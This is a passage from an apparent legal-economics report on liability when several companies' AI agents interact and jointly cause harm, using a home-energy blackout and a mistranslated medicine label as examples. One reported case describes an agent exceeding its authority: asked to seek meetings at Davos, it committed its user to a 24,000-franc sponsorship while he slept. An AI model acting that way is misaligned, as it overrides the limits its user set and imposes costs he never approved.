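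A single provider only has to test the groups that include its own product: 99 pairs, 4,851 groups of three and 156,849 groups of four. A thousand computers working in parallel could test the groups of four in about a week. Access is a bigger problem, because the provider would need working copies of 99 other products, most of which belong to competitors.

Tran (2026) concludes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that even very sophisticated lists of risks cannot reliably anticipate harm that appears only when systems are in use and interact. The argument is conceptual rather than based on tests, and it seems too sweeping. It applies much better to agents that invent their own signals than to water heaters that all switch on at the same electricity price.

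Nugteren's reply is to test types of situation instead of every possible partner. This requires fewer tests because many systems are interchangeable with respect to a particular danger. If the hundred systems behave in only five different ways when the price drops, there are 70 different groups of four to test, which takes three days.

The home-energy agents would not need even 70 tests. A firm could simulate a network with one copy of its own agents, then two, three and four, and the fourth run would end in a blackout. The firm would need the operator to tell it the network's spare capacity, but it would need nothing from its competitors. The method is weaker for agents that keep learning from one another, and it cannot reveal a type of danger that nobody thought to include in the simulation.

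Nugteren would divide this work by what each party can see. Model providers would document how their models behave in interactions and disclose where they have done no multi-agent testing. The companies that build and use the finished systems would test them in their own environments. This makes sense for a hiring platform, where an employer can see which tools it has connected, but it helps less with home-energy agents, because the households that use them have no means of testing them.

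### What "reasonably foreseeable" could require

Whether a harm is foreseeable depends largely on how precisely one describes it. Any electrical engineer could foresee that thousands of appliances might start together when the electricity price drops, even though nobody could foresee that four particular firms would black out a region on a particular night.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses a proposal that courts treat failures of AI systems as foreseeable as a class, even if no one could have predicted the individual failure. Yao accepts that this can establish a duty of care, but objects that it doesn't divide the fault among several parties. The class can also be too wide to guide companies. If it is "agents may interact badly", every harmful interaction would count as foreseeable, and a company would learn nothing about what to do. A company can test for and design against a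 narrower class, such as "many agents may react to one price at once".

The *Principles of European Tort Law* (2005) support a flexible standard. The European Group on Tort Law, a group of academics, drafted them partly as a proposal for future law, and they bind no court. Under the Principles, reasonable care depends on how foreseeable the damage is, how dangerous the activity is, what expertise can be expected of the person carrying it out, and what precautions would cost. On that basis, a firm that controls 50,000 homes and can stagger its starting times with a few lines of code has to try to anticipate more than a hobbyist with ten users.

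Once agents routinely interact, a regulator could reasonably expect a provider to test its agent against copies of itself and a few standard types of partner. The provider could also state how many similar agents it assumed, and test again when the market outgrows that number. Retesting matters because what is foreseeable changes over time. A home-energy firm might plausibly say that the first blackout surprised it, but no seller of such agents could plausibly say this about a similar blackout after investigators had published the cause of the first.

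Harm is harder to foresee when agents learn while in use. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, defined partly as a change that the provider's first assessment did not foresee. Nugteren points out that this definition assumes separate changes rather than continuous learning, and asks for guidance on when learning should trigger a new assessment. Under the Act's wording, a provider that predicts in general terms that its agent will adapt may also have a better argument against reassessment than one that never considered the possibility.

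### How well investigators can find the responsible agent

Someone who wants damages has to reconstruct what happened. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether a language model could do this. They collected 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents worked together to answer a question, for example by searching the web, and got it wrong. Three experts read the logs and agreed on the responsible agent and the decisive step. The researchers define the decisive step as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success, which is a but-for test applied to software. The experts worked for about 84 hours in total, and at first each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own answers.

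The researchers then had GPT-4o examine the logs in three ways. It read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly decided which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was the best method for identifying the right agent, which it did in 53.5% of cases, but it was worse than random guessing at finding the decisive step. Going step by step found that step in 14.2% of cases. No single method achieved both figures, though people often quote them together.

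Later methods do much better. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that identified the responsible agent in 72.3% of the same 184 failures and the responsible step in 50.0%. The program learns what successful runs look like, selects the most unusual 20% of steps, and gives a language model only those steps and their immediate context. Accuracy in identifying the step has more than tripled in little over a year, so the 2025 results understate what is now possible.

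Long records are still a problem. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, re-ran ten earlier methods with newer models and tested their own, which traces the hand-offs between agents backwards from the final result. At best, their method named the right agent in about 70% of the original failures and the right step in about 47%. On a second collection, whose logs averaged 156 steps, it named the right step in only about 24%. Length may not explain the whole drop, because the researchers gave the models the correct answers to the tasks for the original failures but not for the second collection.

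Tracing a failure also depends on what investigators can see. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, recorded 220 failures together with the instructions and inputs that each agent had received. With the full record, an AI investigator identified the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. With only the agents' outputs, the figures fell to about 54% and 17%. Software investigators can also rerun events from the suspected moment with one thing changed, which is rarely possible after a car crash. This raised the figure for identifying the right step, but only to 33.3%.

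A person harmed by several companies' agents will often start without even a full set of the agents' outputs. Court-ordered disclosure could therefore make a large difference, if the companies have kept the records.

The studies also define responsibility differently. If one company's agent invents a fact and another company's fact-checking agent lets it through, the first agent would be responsible under the 2025 study's definition because its mistake came first. Chen and colleagues would hold the checker responsible, because the system could still have recovered until the check failed. A court could hold both companies responsible, so a benchmark that accepts only one answer doesn't match the legal question very well.

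Kim and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. They asked three experts to mark every step they thought had led to failure in 289 logs. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the marked steps, and 56.1% were marked by just one expert. The researchers conclude that many failures have several valid causes and that earlier tests made language models look worse than they are. Some of the disagreement may reflect how strict each expert was, since they could mark as many steps as they liked. But it still suggests that a company in court could often find a competent expert who honestly blames somebody else.

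All these experiments involve agents that cooperate on one task and leave one record. The home-energy agents share neither a task nor a record, and their logs contain no mistaken steps. Their harm is still fairly easy to trace factually, because electricity meters would show that each firm's 50,000 homes started at the same moment. It is harder to determine whether the law would treat such a visible contribution as a cause.

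### How an extra firm changes the but-for test

The table shows the results of the but-for test as more firms join the home-energy market. Each firm adds 150 MW, and the network has 500 MW to spare.

| Firms | Total load | Load without one of them | Is each firm a but-for cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 600 MW | 450 MW, no blackout | Yes |
| 5 | 750 MW | 600 MW, blackout | No |
| 6 | 900 MW | 750 MW, blackout | No |

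The test works well with four firms, because all four are causes and the law has no difficulty with damage that has several causes. A court dealing with fault would compare a firm's conduct with that of a careful firm, rather than imagine that the firm did not exist, but the result is the same. One firm spreading its starting times over six hours would have prevented the blackout if there were four firms, but with six the peak would still have been 800 MW.

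The result for five or six firms is hard to defend. More firms have overloaded the network further, yet each can escape liability because the others would have overloaded it anyway. Courts have long rejected this defence where each contribution alone would have been enough to cause the harm. In *Corey v. Havener* (1902), two riders on noisy motorised cycles passed a horse-drawn wagon and frightened the horse. The Massachusetts court allowed the injured driver to recover from both riders, even if either one alone would have caused the accident. The Principles similarly treat each activity as a cause if each alone would have caused the damage at the same time. But this rule does not cover a home-energy firm, which alone uses less than a third of the spare capacity.

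The UK Supreme Court discussed a closer example in *FCA v Arch* (2021), a dispute about insurance for businesses that closed during the Covid pandemic. The court imagined twenty people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No single push was necessary or sufficient, but the court thought it reasonable to call each one a cause. It likewise treated individual Covid infections as causes of the government's restrictions. The reasoning fits six home-energy firms almost exactly, although the case was about the meaning of insurance contracts and does not bind courts in the EU.

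Legal theorists have a more formal version, the NESS test, which H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré suggested and Richard Wright developed. Under this test, a contribution is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the harm. Six firms form 15 groups of four, each sufficient for a blackout, and every firm belongs to ten of these groups. Removing a firm from any of its ten groups lowers that group's load to 450 MW, which is too little to cause a blackout, so each firm counts as a cause.

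A neighbour who switched on a kettle would also count as a cause under the NESS test, because some combination of appliances falls just short of the limit without the kettle and exceeds it with the kettle. A court using the test would therefore need a further requirement, such as carelessness or a minimum contribution. Since January 2025, Belgium's Civil Code has included an exception to the but-for test for a contribution that was unnecessary only because other simultaneous events were enough to cause the damage. This seems to describe the contribution of each of the six firms.

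### How courts divide responsibility

Suppose a court accepts that all six firms caused the blackout and that each is otherwise liable. Joint and several liability, the usual rule in Europe when several wrongdoers cause the same damage, would let the couple with the oxygen machine collect their full €6,000 from one firm. If each firm owed only its share, the couple would have to collect €1,000 from each of the six and would lose €1,000 for every bankrupt firm.

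With alternative causes, by contrast, one of several parties did the damage, but nobody can tell which. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters in California carelessly fired in the direction of a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Since he could not prove whose pellet it was, the court required each hunter to prove that the pellet was not his own. Neither could, so the court held both liable.

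In an equivalent case with agents, a patient's record might pass through two companies' agents and come out with the wrong dose. Both companies carelessly left out a check, and the log showing which agent changed the dose is missing. The patient loses €10,000. In England, Denmark and Italy, a claimant normally has to show that a defendant more probably than not caused the damage. If the two companies are equally likely to have caused it, the probability for each is no more than 50%, and without a special rule the patient gets nothing.

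Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland have such a rule in their legislation and can hold each company liable for the full €10,000. The Principles would instead make each liable in proportion to the likelihood that it caused the damage, so each would owe €5,000. Belgium's new code also divides liability by probability. The full-liability rule protects the patient better if one company is bankrupt, but it can make a company pay for all of the damage when there is only a 50% chance that it caused it.

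These rules usually require that each defendant behaved wrongly and could have caused the damage. They help a claimant who has found two careless companies, but not a claimant who knows only that one of ten agents made a mistake. An attribution tool might rule out some of the agents, but being right about 72% of benchmark failures does not make it 72% likely to be right about a particular accident. German judges also normally have to be convinced of a fact, so finding it more likely than not would not be enough.

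Market-share liability goes further. It comes from cases about DES, a drug that pregnant women took and that harmed their daughters years later. Many companies had sold the same drug, and few of the daughters could find out which company had made the one their mothers took. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California let a claimant recover from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected this approach in its own DES case in 1992 and held that each manufacturer could be liable for the whole loss unless it proved that its product was not the cause. In 2009, the French Court of Cassation also required manufacturers to prove that their product had not caused the harm.

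In the home-energy case, the meters record what each firm's agents used, so market shares aren't needed as a substitute for evidence. A German climate case offers a better model. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the energy company RWE for a share of the cost of flood protection equal to its share of global emissions, less than 0.5%. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed the claim because the danger to his house was too small, but it accepted that a large emitter could in principle have to contribute in proportion to its emissions. By that logic, a firm responsible for 150 of 900 MW would pay a sixth. But the claim was about preventing damage to property, and it is uncertain whether a court would apply the same approach to compensation after a blackout.

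There is no common European answer to many of these cases. *Causal Uncertainty*, which compares English, Belgian, French, German and Dutch law, finds that all five aim at fair compensation but that their methods and results differ surprisingly widely. Roughly, the position is as follows:

| Situation | Law in EU countries | The Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Every contribution was necessary | Each is a cause, and joint liability is usual | The same |
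| Each contribution alone was enough | Widely accepted as causes, though the reasoning varies | Each is a cause |
| One of several did it, but it is unclear which | Divided between full joint liability, shares by probability and ordinary proof | Shares by probability |
| No contribution was necessary or enough alone | Few clear rules, with Belgium an apparent exception | Possibly equal shares |
| Only market shares are known | No general acceptance | A similar rule for cases with many victims |

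The entry on equal shares comes from a provision in the Principles for cases where no activity caused the whole damage or any identifiable part of it. The provision presumes that the likely contributors caused equal shares. Its drafters had uncertain contributions in mind, but the home-energy firms' contributions are known. A court could still use the provision as a guide, but in many EU countries a firm sued over a six-firm blackout would have a real chance of defending itself successfully.

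### When an agent chooses its own partners

All the firms so far decided what to sell and where. In some newer products, an agent picks other companies' agents while it is running. Srinivasan argues that this breaks an assumption behind the rules on component parts, that somebody selects fixed components and assembles them into a product. Here the agent assembles the combination within seconds, and no human has chosen it.

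Suppose a clinic's agent must produce a medicine label for a Spanish-speaking patient. It picks a translation agent, which leaves the dosing instruction "once a day" in English because the clinic's rules require it. That agent picks a formatting agent, which treats the text as Spanish and turns number words into digits. "Once" is Spanish for eleven, so the label tells the patient to take eleven tablets a day. Both agents' steps meet the but-for test, because removing either one would have left the label correct, but it is unclear who should have foreseen the error.

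If there are 50 candidates for each of the two jobs, the clinic's agent could end up with any of 2,500 pairs. Its developer cannot test them all, but it wrote the rule the agent uses to choose. It could have limited the choice to agents approved for medical text, or had the agent compare the dose on the finished label with the prescription. A court can therefore ask whether a careful developer would let an agent choose any partner for a medical label and print the result unchecked, without asking whether the developer foresaw this particular pair.

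Yao would use the interaction log to find where events departed from what the user had authorised. In one of Yao's examples, which the *New York Times* reported in March 2026, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs. The method suits this case because the task included seeking meetings but not making a large financial commitment. It is less helpful in the medicine label case, where every agent stayed within its task.

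Legislation has so far dealt mainly with the defense that an AI system acted autonomously. Since January 2026, a California law has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from using this defense. Srinivasan notes that this doesn't settle which company should be held responsible when three companies' systems interact. She suggests that lawmakers choose between joint liability, liability divided according to fault, and a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise.

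Under the presumption, the patient would know whom to sue, and the developer would have a reason to be selective about partners. But the developer might be a small company with no contract that lets it recover money from the translation and formatting companies, and it could recover money only if identifiers and logs showed which agents had taken part. The presumption also would not help the couple in the blackout, because no agent brought the home-energy firms together.

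## Whether the prospect of damages would prevent the harm

Even when a court can establish who caused a blackout, its judgment comes after the power has failed. Liability prevents harm only if companies expect damages to cost them more than precautions. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares this incentive with safety rules and lists four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party causing harm can pay for it, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run.

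### Shavell's four conditions

Liability has an advantage where companies understand their own activities better than the state does. The maker of a heating controller, for example, usually knows better than any official how it might fail. But knowledge of interactive risk is scattered among the firms and the network operator. An authority that collected it would know more about the danger than any of them, but might be the last to hear of a new kind of agent, so differences in knowledge don't always favour regulation.

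A small company can help to cause more harm than it could pay damages for. For example, a developer with five employees can supply one of the agents that together black out a region.

The low chance of a lawsuit is the biggest obstacle to deterring interactive harm through damages. A driver who overpays by €1.40 for petrol will not sue, and probably never finds out about the overcharge. Victims of a blackout know they have suffered a loss, but when five or more home-energy firms are involved, each can argue that the power would have failed even without its involvement.

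The fourth condition, administrative cost, is less one-sided. Courts act only after something goes wrong, whereas a regulator also spends money on products that would never have hurt anyone. For this reason, *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* treats tort law as more effective for very unlikely events. But lawsuits with many defendants are expensive. Under Superfund, the US law on contaminated waste sites, dozens of companies can be jointly liable for one site. Acton and Dixon of the RAND Corporation reported in 1992 that 88% of what insurers spent on Superfund claims went to legal and other transaction costs. A rule requiring a random delay in water heaters, by contrast, is cheap to write and check. Liability is therefore more attractive for rare combinations that nobody has thought to regulate than for a danger that engineers already understand.

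Shavell concluded that liability is suited to ordinary accidents, while activities with serious dangers to health or the environment need direct regulation. His later paper *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* presents a formal model that supports using both. Regulators know too little about the risk, and companies may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay, so neither tool achieves the right level of safety alone. This supports keeping liability alongside the AI Act, but gives little reason to expect liability to fill every gap the Act leaves.

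### What the four home-energy firms would do

Suppose a blackout would cost €40 million and has a 10% chance of occurring in any year, so the expected harm is €4 million a year. If we ignore the small load from staggered homes, any one of the four firms could prevent the blackout by staggering its own homes, at a cost of €0.5 million a year. Society would be €3.5 million a year better off if one firm acted.

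If damages are certain and the firms split them equally, each firm expects to pay €1 million a year as long as nobody acts. Staggering costs half as much, and the risk disappears if even one firm does it, so a firm that expects no help from the others will act. But a firm does better if a competitor acts, because it then pays nothing. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. In the standard solution for identical firms that cannot agree on who should act, each does so with a probability of about 21%, which leaves a 40% chance that none does. The yearly risk of a blackout therefore falls from 10% to about 4%.

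Now suppose claims succeed only 30% of the time. Each firm expects to pay €0.3 million, less than the cost of staggering, so none acts. With an equal split, claims would have to succeed more than half the time before even one firm had a reason to act.

Under full joint liability, a firm that pays the victims in full can recover the others' shares, so if all four are liable and solvent, each still ends up paying a quarter. Whether joint liability gives firms more reason to act depends on why claims fail. If victims have a separate 30% chance against each firm, perhaps because each has kept different records, the chance of winning against at least one is 76%. Each firm then expects to pay €0.76 million on average, and acting becomes worthwhile. If all four claims depend on the same legal question, such as whether a program that works as designed can be defective, they succeed or fail together,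 so the chance stays at 30% and joint liability changes nothing. The second case seems more likely here, because the firms' agents all behave the same way.

In *Total Liability for Excessive Harm*, Cooter and Porat (2004) go further and propose making every participant liable for all of the excessive harm, meaning the harm beyond what would occur if everyone took proper care. Their proposal is meant for harm such as pollution, where an authority can measure the total much more easily than each company's share. In the home-energy case, each firm would face the full €40 million. Even if only 30% of claims succeeded, it would expect to pay €1.2 million and would have a reason to act. However, if all four still waited for one another and lost in court, they would pay a combined €160 million for a €40 million blackout. In markets where one careless company is enough to cause the harm, careful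 companies would also have to pay.

A legal duty on every firm to stagger its homes works regardless of who would win in court, provided that somebody enforces it. It also removes any reason for a firm to wait for a competitor to do it. It costs €2 million a year in total, which is less than the harm but four times what is necessary.

| Rule | What each firm expects to pay if nobody acts | Result |
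|---|---|---|
| Certain damages, split equally | €1 million | Acting pays, but waiting for a competitor can pay more |
| 30% chance of damages, split equally | €0.3 million | Nobody acts |
| Joint liability, with a separate 30% chance against each firm | €0.76 million | Acting pays, but waiting can pay more |
| Liability of each firm for the whole harm, with a 30% chance | €1.2 million | Acting pays, but waiting can pay more |
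| Duty on every firm | A penalty for breaking the rule | All four act, for €2 million in total |

A regulator could reduce the cost by requiring each firm to stagger only a quarter of its homes. The load would then be 450 MW, just within the network's limit, and if the cost depends on the number of homes, each firm would pay €125,000. But the regulator would have to know how many firms there are. If a fifth firm joined under the same rule, the load would rise to about 563 MW and the power would fail.

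A tax could also make up for weak liability. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, recommends using liability fully and adding a tax only to replace the incentive lost because victims may not sue. With a 30% success rate, the lost incentive is €0.7 million per firm. If each firm that did not stagger paid this amount every year, all four would stagger, at the same total cost as under the duty. Unlike liability, the tax requires the state to estimate the risk in advance.

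The firms could solve the problem themselves. Together they expect to pay €1.2 million in damages at a 30% success rate, so they would save money by having one firm stagger its homes and sharing the €0.5 million cost. Four firms might agree to this if competition law allows it, but forty would find it much harder because each could refuse to pay and still be protected. Such a contract would also leave the victims' position unclear. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that a contract allocates risk only between its parties, and that a stranger harmed by emergent collective behaviour must rely on the common law, if it provides any remedy. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on law and technology, has left open how contract and the common law interact when several AI agents are involved.

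### What changes when several companies could prevent the harm

Lawyers and economists often favour placing liability on whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show in *Least-Cost Avoidance* that this rule is not always the best way to get the cheapest precaution when either of two parties could have prevented the accident. If each home-energy firm knew only its own costs, each could easily do nothing under such a rule because it assumed a competitor could stagger more cheaply.

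*Governing AI Agents* (2025) proposes two criteria for dividing liability among those who design, deploy and use agents: their ability to prevent harm and their resources to pay for it afterwards. These are more practical than asking who is most to blame, because companies could respond to that question by pointing to their agents' autonomy. But the criteria can conflict. A small developer may be the only company able to prevent a blackout by adding a delay to its software, and also the company least able to pay for the damage.

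Theory gives a clearer answer when it is uncertain which of several companies caused the harm. *Uncertainty Over Causation and The Determination of Civil Liability* (Shavell, 1983) finds that liability in proportion to the probability of causation is better than any other criterion and leads to ideal behaviour in the model. Suppose the two companies whose agents handle patient records each cause half of the wrong doses that nobody can trace. If each pays half the damages every time, over the years it pays for about as much harm as it causes. Under the ordinary standard of proof, neither ever pays, so neither has a financial reason to check its agent's work.

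This result does not help with the home-energy firms, whose contributions are known, but economists have another approach. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 1999) distinguishes between whether an act turned out to cause the harm and whether it raised the risk beforehand. When six home-energy firms all switch on together, none of them is a but-for cause. But if usually only some of them switch on at the same moment, each extra firm makes it more likely that four will coincide. A rule meant to influence conduct has good reason to consider that increase in risk, because a firm programs its agents before anyone knows what will happen on a particular night.

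Juries may also divide responsibility in ways that weaken the incentive. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) uses an experiment with mock jurors to describe "blame leakage" from an AI system to its user, which can reduce a victim's compensation. The study recommends joint and several liability for companies and users who carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause a harm that cannot be divided, though it acknowledges that this could slow deployment. The proposal would help a clinic's patient if two companies had both skipped a check, but it would not help blackout victims if a court found that no home-energy firm was careless.

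Much of this is theory. The available studies of other industries mostly examine one company's effect on its victims, and they cover insolvency and insurance more than whether several companies wait for one another to act.

### Harm larger than a company's assets

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines parties that cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. Each home-energy firm's share of the blackout is €10 million, but a firm with €3 million in assets can lose only €3 million. Even if damages are certain, it therefore expects to pay €0.3 million a year and does not stagger its homes. It would make the same choice if it could pay its full share but claims succeeded only 30% of the time.

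In *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (1997), van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon explain that a firm with too little wealth may file for bankruptcy as soon as a major accident occurs, so it is unlikely to choose the best level of care or scale of operation. There is some evidence that companies organise themselves to take advantage of this. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied US industries in which workers face long-term hazards and found that the number of small companies had grown as liability increased, which would make sense if large companies were moving dangerous work into businesses with few assets.

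Joint liability can prevent a blackout even when only one firm could pay most of the damages. Suppose three of the home-energy firms have €3 million each and the fourth is a large energy company. After a blackout, the small firms would pay €9 million between them and the large one would have to cover the other €31 million. Its expected liability is therefore €3.1 million a year if damages are certain, or €0.93 million if claims succeed 30% of the time. Either amount is enough to make it stagger its homes, and it cannot gain by waiting for its small competitors to act, because they have no reason to. The region keeps its power, although the large company may fairly object to paying for everyone's safety.

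Lawmakers can instead require every company to have a minimum amount of assets before it enters the market. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that such a requirement keeps out companies that would take too little care, but also some whose products would do more good than harm. The best requirement in the model is therefore lower than the full harm a company could cause.

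Compulsory insurance lets small companies stay in the market. In one of Shavell's examples, a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the person's expected payment is $1,000. With compulsory cover of $500,000, the premium is $5,000, so the person has to consider more of the risk when deciding whether to go ahead at all.

Insurance can also make people more careful if the insurer can observe their precautions and reward them with a lower premium. Otherwise, the premium stays the same whatever the customer does, and insurance takes away part of the reason to be careful. A 2004 study of US car insurance by Cohen and Dehejia found that compulsory insurance led to more traffic deaths, which suggests that this weaker incentive can matter in practice.

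An insurer that covers only one home-energy firm can check whether that firm staggers its homes, but the interactive risk also depends on the other three firms. An insurer that covers all four expects to pay €1.2 million a year even at a 30% success rate, so it could solve the volunteer's dilemma by paying one firm €0.5 million to stagger and still come out €0.7 million ahead.

### Insurers' moves to exclude AI

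However, an insurer may not want all four firms as customers, because interacting systems can cause losses for many policyholders at once. Insurance works best when losses are independent, as when a few of a million drivers crash in a given week.

Many insurers have begun to limit their exposure to AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), broad AI exclusions were also emerging by May 2026 in policies that protect company directors, and some insurers had excluded AI from professional cover for design firms. Insurers that cover employers against claims by staff were asking for documented controls on bias.

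Insurers have not withdrawn all cover for AI. An exclusion for generative AI may not apply to a home-energy program that only forecasts prices, and many older policies do not mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and in 2026 they were narrowing the wording of such policies. A company may therefore find out whether it is covered only when it makes a claim.

The market for AI-specific insurance is growing. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* lists a policy from Armilla that has covered up to $25 million since January 2026, and one from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company that covers up to $50 million and is tied to an audit. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB launched a product for small businesses in March 2026. Amounts like these could pay for one firm's €10 million share of the blackout, if the terms cover it. An audit might also improve an agent's design, but an audit of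 only one company's agents can miss the same combined effects that the AI Act's checks miss.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophic risks from advanced AI, because policies exclude some losses, such as those from war-like acts, and limit each claim. Mandatory insurance for such risks would be the biggest change from current practice, "for better or worse". A mandate would fail if no insurer offered the required policy, because companies would have to leave the market or the state would have to provide the cover.

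### Compensation without a culprit

A compensation fund pays victims without first establishing who is liable. Every EU country has a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers. But a hit-and-run driver has usually done something wrong, even if never identified, whereas investigators of interactive harm may know every company involved and still find nobody to blame.

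Legal scholars Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner propose a fund for such cases in *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). If a single autonomous agent causes harm, they would hold the company behind it liable, much as an employer is liable for an employee. If human and machine decisions are too intertwined to separate, they would hold the whole enterprise liable. They would use the fund to impose collective liability for interconnected systems, where no single agent's decision explains the harm. The home-energy agents fit this last group imperfectly, since electricity meters record what each firm contributed, but their victims have much the same trouble finding someone who is legally responsible.

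Whether a compensation fund helps prevent harm depends heavily on who pays into it and how. In the United States, compensation for vaccine injuries is funded by a fixed tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease the vaccine protects against. The tax is the same for safer and more dangerous vaccines, so the pressure to improve safety has to come from regulators and other sources.

US nuclear power uses a different liability model. Operators must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, the operators of all the country's reactors contribute up to a limit. Each therefore has a financial interest in its competitors' safety, which home-energy firms currently lack. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, note that the cap on this liability helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the damage itself. Somebody else has to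 bear any loss above the cap.

A fund can weaken a company's incentive to take care if the company's contribution doesn't depend on its conduct. Shavell reports that economists often assume government deposit insurance costs a bank the same however risky its loans are, and so encourages it to make riskier ones. If taxpayers financed a blackout fund, or if every home-energy firm paid a permanent flat fee, no firm would save anything by staggering its homes.

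However, lawsuits that succeed only 30% of the time leave little incentive for a fund to weaken. Suppose a fund pays for every blackout in full and recalculates its fees each year. If it expects to pay €4 million, each of the four firms owes €1 million. If one firm staggers its homes, the expected cost and the fees drop to zero, so each firm has the same reason to act as it would if damages were certain. To stop the firms from waiting for one another to act, the fund could also pay one firm €0.5 million to stagger and charge all four €125,000 each. Liability could continue alongside the fund, which would pay the victims first and then recover the money from any company that was careless.

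Deciding who belongs to the fund is harder. The four home-energy firms are easy to find because their customers' appliances connect to one network, but agents that meet online may come from any country and any industry. If only large, visible companies paid into the fund, they would be charged for damage that others helped to cause. Using public money would avoid this, but Tran questions whether states should underwrite private AI risks when the technology, unlike vaccination, does not clearly provide a public good. Taxpayers could reasonably object to covering the risks of software that lowers some households' electricity bills.
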